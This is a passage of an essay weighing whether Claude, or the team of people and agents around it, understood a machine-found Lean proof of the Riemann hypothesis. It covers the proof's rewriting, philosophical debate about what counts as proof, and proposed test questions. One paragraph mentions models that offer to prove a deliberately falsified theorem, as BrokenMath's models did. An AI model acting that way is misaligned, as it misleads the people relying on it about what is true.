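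Others tried to shorten the code. Deleting everything the final theorem didn't use would have saved at most about 8%, according to Jay, and contributors to the Lean community's version removed about a fifth in all. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original, and Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it.

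The rewriting has not made the proof easy. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, says he still does not find it elegant. By 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the new edition but had reduced the number of definitions and lemmas it depends on by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks further progress needs a bigger idea. He also points out that the proof at one point uses a positive number without computing it. Lean can check the proof without that value, but a mathematician who wanted to know why the theorem is true might well ask what the number is.

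Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

### Proofs at different stages of digestion

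Terence Tao calls this work "digestion". In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and publishing it. He calls the last stage canonicalization, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares shows that a shorter proof is not always better digested, so the 76,000-line edition may be further from the right proof than the longer edition with explanations.

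According to Torres, Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how digested they were. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids was readable. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations was also readable, but its written version was incomplete. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, was the least digested.

An earlier Navier–Stokes proof came from OpenAI on 8 September. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean. The proof came with a paper, so it seemed better understood than the Riemann proof. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the code differ in places, so a reader who works through the paper may come to understand a slightly different argument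 from the one Lean checked.

People have got furthest in understanding the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted it, and Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

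Experts can understand a proof that a random search produced, as Hamami and Morris's example shows, so their understanding of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof does not show that the system understood it. Nor does human difficulty with the Riemann proof show that Claude did not understand it, because people may fail to understand a proof merely because it is long or combines fields that no one person knows. Torres mentions the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

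### Whether anybody has to understand a proof

Some philosophers hold that a theorem nobody understands does not yet have a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, readers can check the argument for themselves. This requires a proof that mathematicians can understand and share. A formal proof that only a machine can check is neither intelligible nor shareable, so readers have to trust a program as they might trust an expert.

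De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs have gaps and mistakes, and that mathematicians often take results from other fields on trust, but they argue that mathematicians can check them. The hardest case for this argument is the classification of finite simple groups, which a reader raises in a comment on *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026). The original proof fills well over 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors. The reader remarks that mathematicians accept it even though nobody understands all of it.

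They could answer that somebody understood each part of the classification, so an outsider who doubted one case could write to a person who had worked on it. When the Riemann code appeared, there may have been long stretches that no person could have answered questions about. This difference seems real, but it leaves them requiring only that each part be intelligible to someone. That is weaker than their original requirement, because nobody has to understand the whole. The Riemann proof could gradually meet the weaker requirement as people work through Rubinstein's thirteen statements.

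Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, objected to the release itself, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that one does not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that Conrad's standard comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, that this is no longer the case, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. Persiflage borrows a comparison from Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge found a book in an infinite library and took it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. In a footnote, Persiflage accepts a reader's complaint that this makes Alpöge sound too passive.

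Journals and prize committees need rules about what counts as a proof, so the dispute about the word is worth having. But De Toffoli and Duede define a proof by what it does for people, so even if they are right, Claude could have understood something that isn't a proof by their definition.

### Understanding or search

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the result as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental work there is. On Avigad's account, this claim about ability is also close to a claim about understanding, since someone who can find a proof that experts missed for 150 years has one of the most impressive abilities on his list.

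Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, interprets the same events differently. He stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He also calls the proof inelegant and says that nobody has drawn general lessons from it. He bases the charge of inelegance partly on the figure of 250,000 pages, which was a joke, but 17.5 million lines would support it just as well.

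A more radical sceptic might say that the machines only searched, with models proposing plausible steps and Lean rejecting the ones that failed until some attempt produced a proof. The scale of the Navier–Stokes project gives this some support. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a hundred years. But they can't have tried every possible proof. Even with just ten possible lines at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 lines, too many for any computer to try.

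But Alpöge reports that Claude proposed the length of the chain of lifts, and that the length makes sense in hindsight, given what each lift is for. A suggestion that fits the construction's purpose so well looks more like planning than luck. However, this is one anecdote from someone who worked closely with Claude at the company that sells it. Claude might have tried many lengths, or found a reason only after the calculation worked. Anthropic could publish the sessions, which would at least show whether Claude gave a reason before its first attempt.

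The shortened edition is evidence both for and against Claude's understanding of the proof. People and models rewrote it at 1/230 of its length within five days, so the original code was badly organised. But the rewriting required someone to see which tools the argument needed, and Claude took part in that too. It is unclear how much of this work Claude did and how much Sernau and his colleagues did.

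### What the understander would be

"Did Claude understand the proof?" has no definite answer until we say what "Claude" refers to. One candidate is the trained weights, the most stable part of the system. Working through a proof changes a mathematician, but the weights were the same after the last session as before the first. At most they resemble a mathematician who could find the proof again, and we don't know how reliably they would. A later model trained on the published code would be different, though it might just have memorised parts of it.

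Another candidate is a single session, in which a model works with the text in front of it. If a line of Lean takes ten tokens, the original proof has about 175 million, far too many for one session. The compact edition would have under a million, and some models have accepted that much text since 2024. The entire proof could therefore now fit in one session, which was impossible on 20 November. Fitting it in isn't enough for understanding, since a model can use the text badly. It isn't obviously necessary either, since human readers of a long proof keep the plan in mind and look up the rest.

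The team of agents did have the whole proof, spread over many sessions and shared files. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a similar arrangement on a US Navy ship in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and another drew them on a chart. Together they knew where the ship was, though no sailor did the whole job. Some philosophers credit understanding to a whole mathematical community in a similar way.

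Whether that is right depends on what it takes for a group to understand a proof. On a summative account, all or most of its members must understand it. By that standard, the specialists who classified the finite simple groups did not understand their own proof, which is hard to accept. Nor did a team of agents that each saw a few files understand theirs. On other accounts, the members' partial understanding only has to fit together in the right way, as it mostly did for the classification. Specialists knew one another's results, agreed on a division into cases, and could say what each case contributed. Even so, they announced the proof as finished in the early 1980s while one large case was still incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004.

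A team that works with Lean can't leave a gap like that, but it also needs less understanding to succeed. An agent can apply a lemma after reading only its statement, and Lean reports an error if the pieces don't fit. A finished proof must therefore fit together logically, but perhaps no person or agent on the team could explain why each piece is there. One could test this by weakening a lemma and asking the team, before it runs Lean again, which later results might fail and how to repair them. Specialists in finite groups could have answered such questions about their own proof.

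Understanding shared by a group can also disappear. Several specialists on finite groups set out to write a shorter, unified proof, partly because they feared the knowledge would die with the people who had it. A model's session may last hours rather than decades, and whatever the model has grasped is lost when the session ends unless it is written into the files. Only one file of the code had comments, so very little of that understanding was saved.

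The last candidate includes the human partners. It has a good claim on the plan account, because both the human and the model made decisions. Alpöge chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, and Claude suggested the length of the chain and supplied much of the technical detail. Marcus's point about guidance is important here because, if the person made the decisions at the top of the plan and the model made those lower down, the pair may have grasped a plan that neither had in full. The Aaronson–Ambainis and Navier–Stokes proofs would need separate answers, since people seem to have played different roles in each.

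### Questions somebody could ask now

A model's account of the plan would be poor evidence by itself that the model understands the proof. On 28 November Casey Dunn of Yale published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn 2026), an illustrated explanation that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at his request, with a chapter on the proof. The announcement, the map of the argument and Rubinstein's guide were already public, so the model could have summarised them without understanding the proof.

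Changed problems would reveal more, and there are several good ones for the Riemann proof:

| Question | What it tests | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the first step need positive weights? | The role of a condition | With negative weights, a bad zero's contributions might cancel and leave no trace. |
| Which step fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function? | A what-if question | The point at which the argument relies on primes |
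| What would a chain of X^(1/3) lifts give? | The purpose of a construction | A different bound, or the reason there is none |
| Prove the generalised hypothesis for zeros with 0 ≤ x < 1. | Noticing a false theorem | A refusal, with a zero at x = 0 |
| Prove the hypothesis for the number system built from ∛2. | Transfer to a related problem | A new proof, which Lean can check |

The Davenport–Heilbronn function serves the same purpose here as √4 does for the √2 proof. It resembles a Dirichlet L-function and has the mirror symmetry that the third step uses, but it has zeros off the critical line, so the proof must fail for this function before the third step. Unlike the zeta function, it can't be written as a product with one factor for each prime, so a good answer would explain where the proof uses that product.

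Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* uses Lean to test what each clause in the formal statements excludes by removing the clauses one at a time. The statements about L-functions cover only zeros with x > 0. The sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, shows why. It equals (1 − 1/2ˢ)ζ(s), and the first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, that is, at s = 2πki/log 2 for every integer k. These zeros all have x = 0, not 1/2, so changing 0 < x to 0 ≤ x makes the theorem false. A model that offered to prove the altered theorem anyway would be doing what BrokenMath's models did.

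Alpöge expects the method to cover the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns zeta functions of larger number systems. To answer the question about ∛2, a model would have to extend the argument, because the zeta function of the system built from ∛2 doesn't split into Dirichlet L-functions. An examiner would learn little from asking about the Gaussian integers, because their zeta function is ζ(s) times the L-function 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − …, and the existing theorem covers both.

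Nobody seems to have reported putting questions like these to the system that found the proof. People have checked, mapped and rewritten its output. Anthropic describes two of its mathematicians examining Claude's work on an earlier result, from August, about the zeta function. They wanted to understand the work and relate it to earlier research, so their questions were about the mathematics rather than about Claude.

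An examiner would do best to test a version of the model that has no internet access and whose training data ends before 20 November, because explanations of the proof are spreading quickly. The examiner could put each question to the model without any files, to a single session with the compact edition, and to a team of agents with Lean. If only the team could say where the argument breaks for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, that would be a reason to credit the understanding to the team. If the single session could do it without running Lean, it would be hard to argue that the agents had only tried steps until a checker accepted them.
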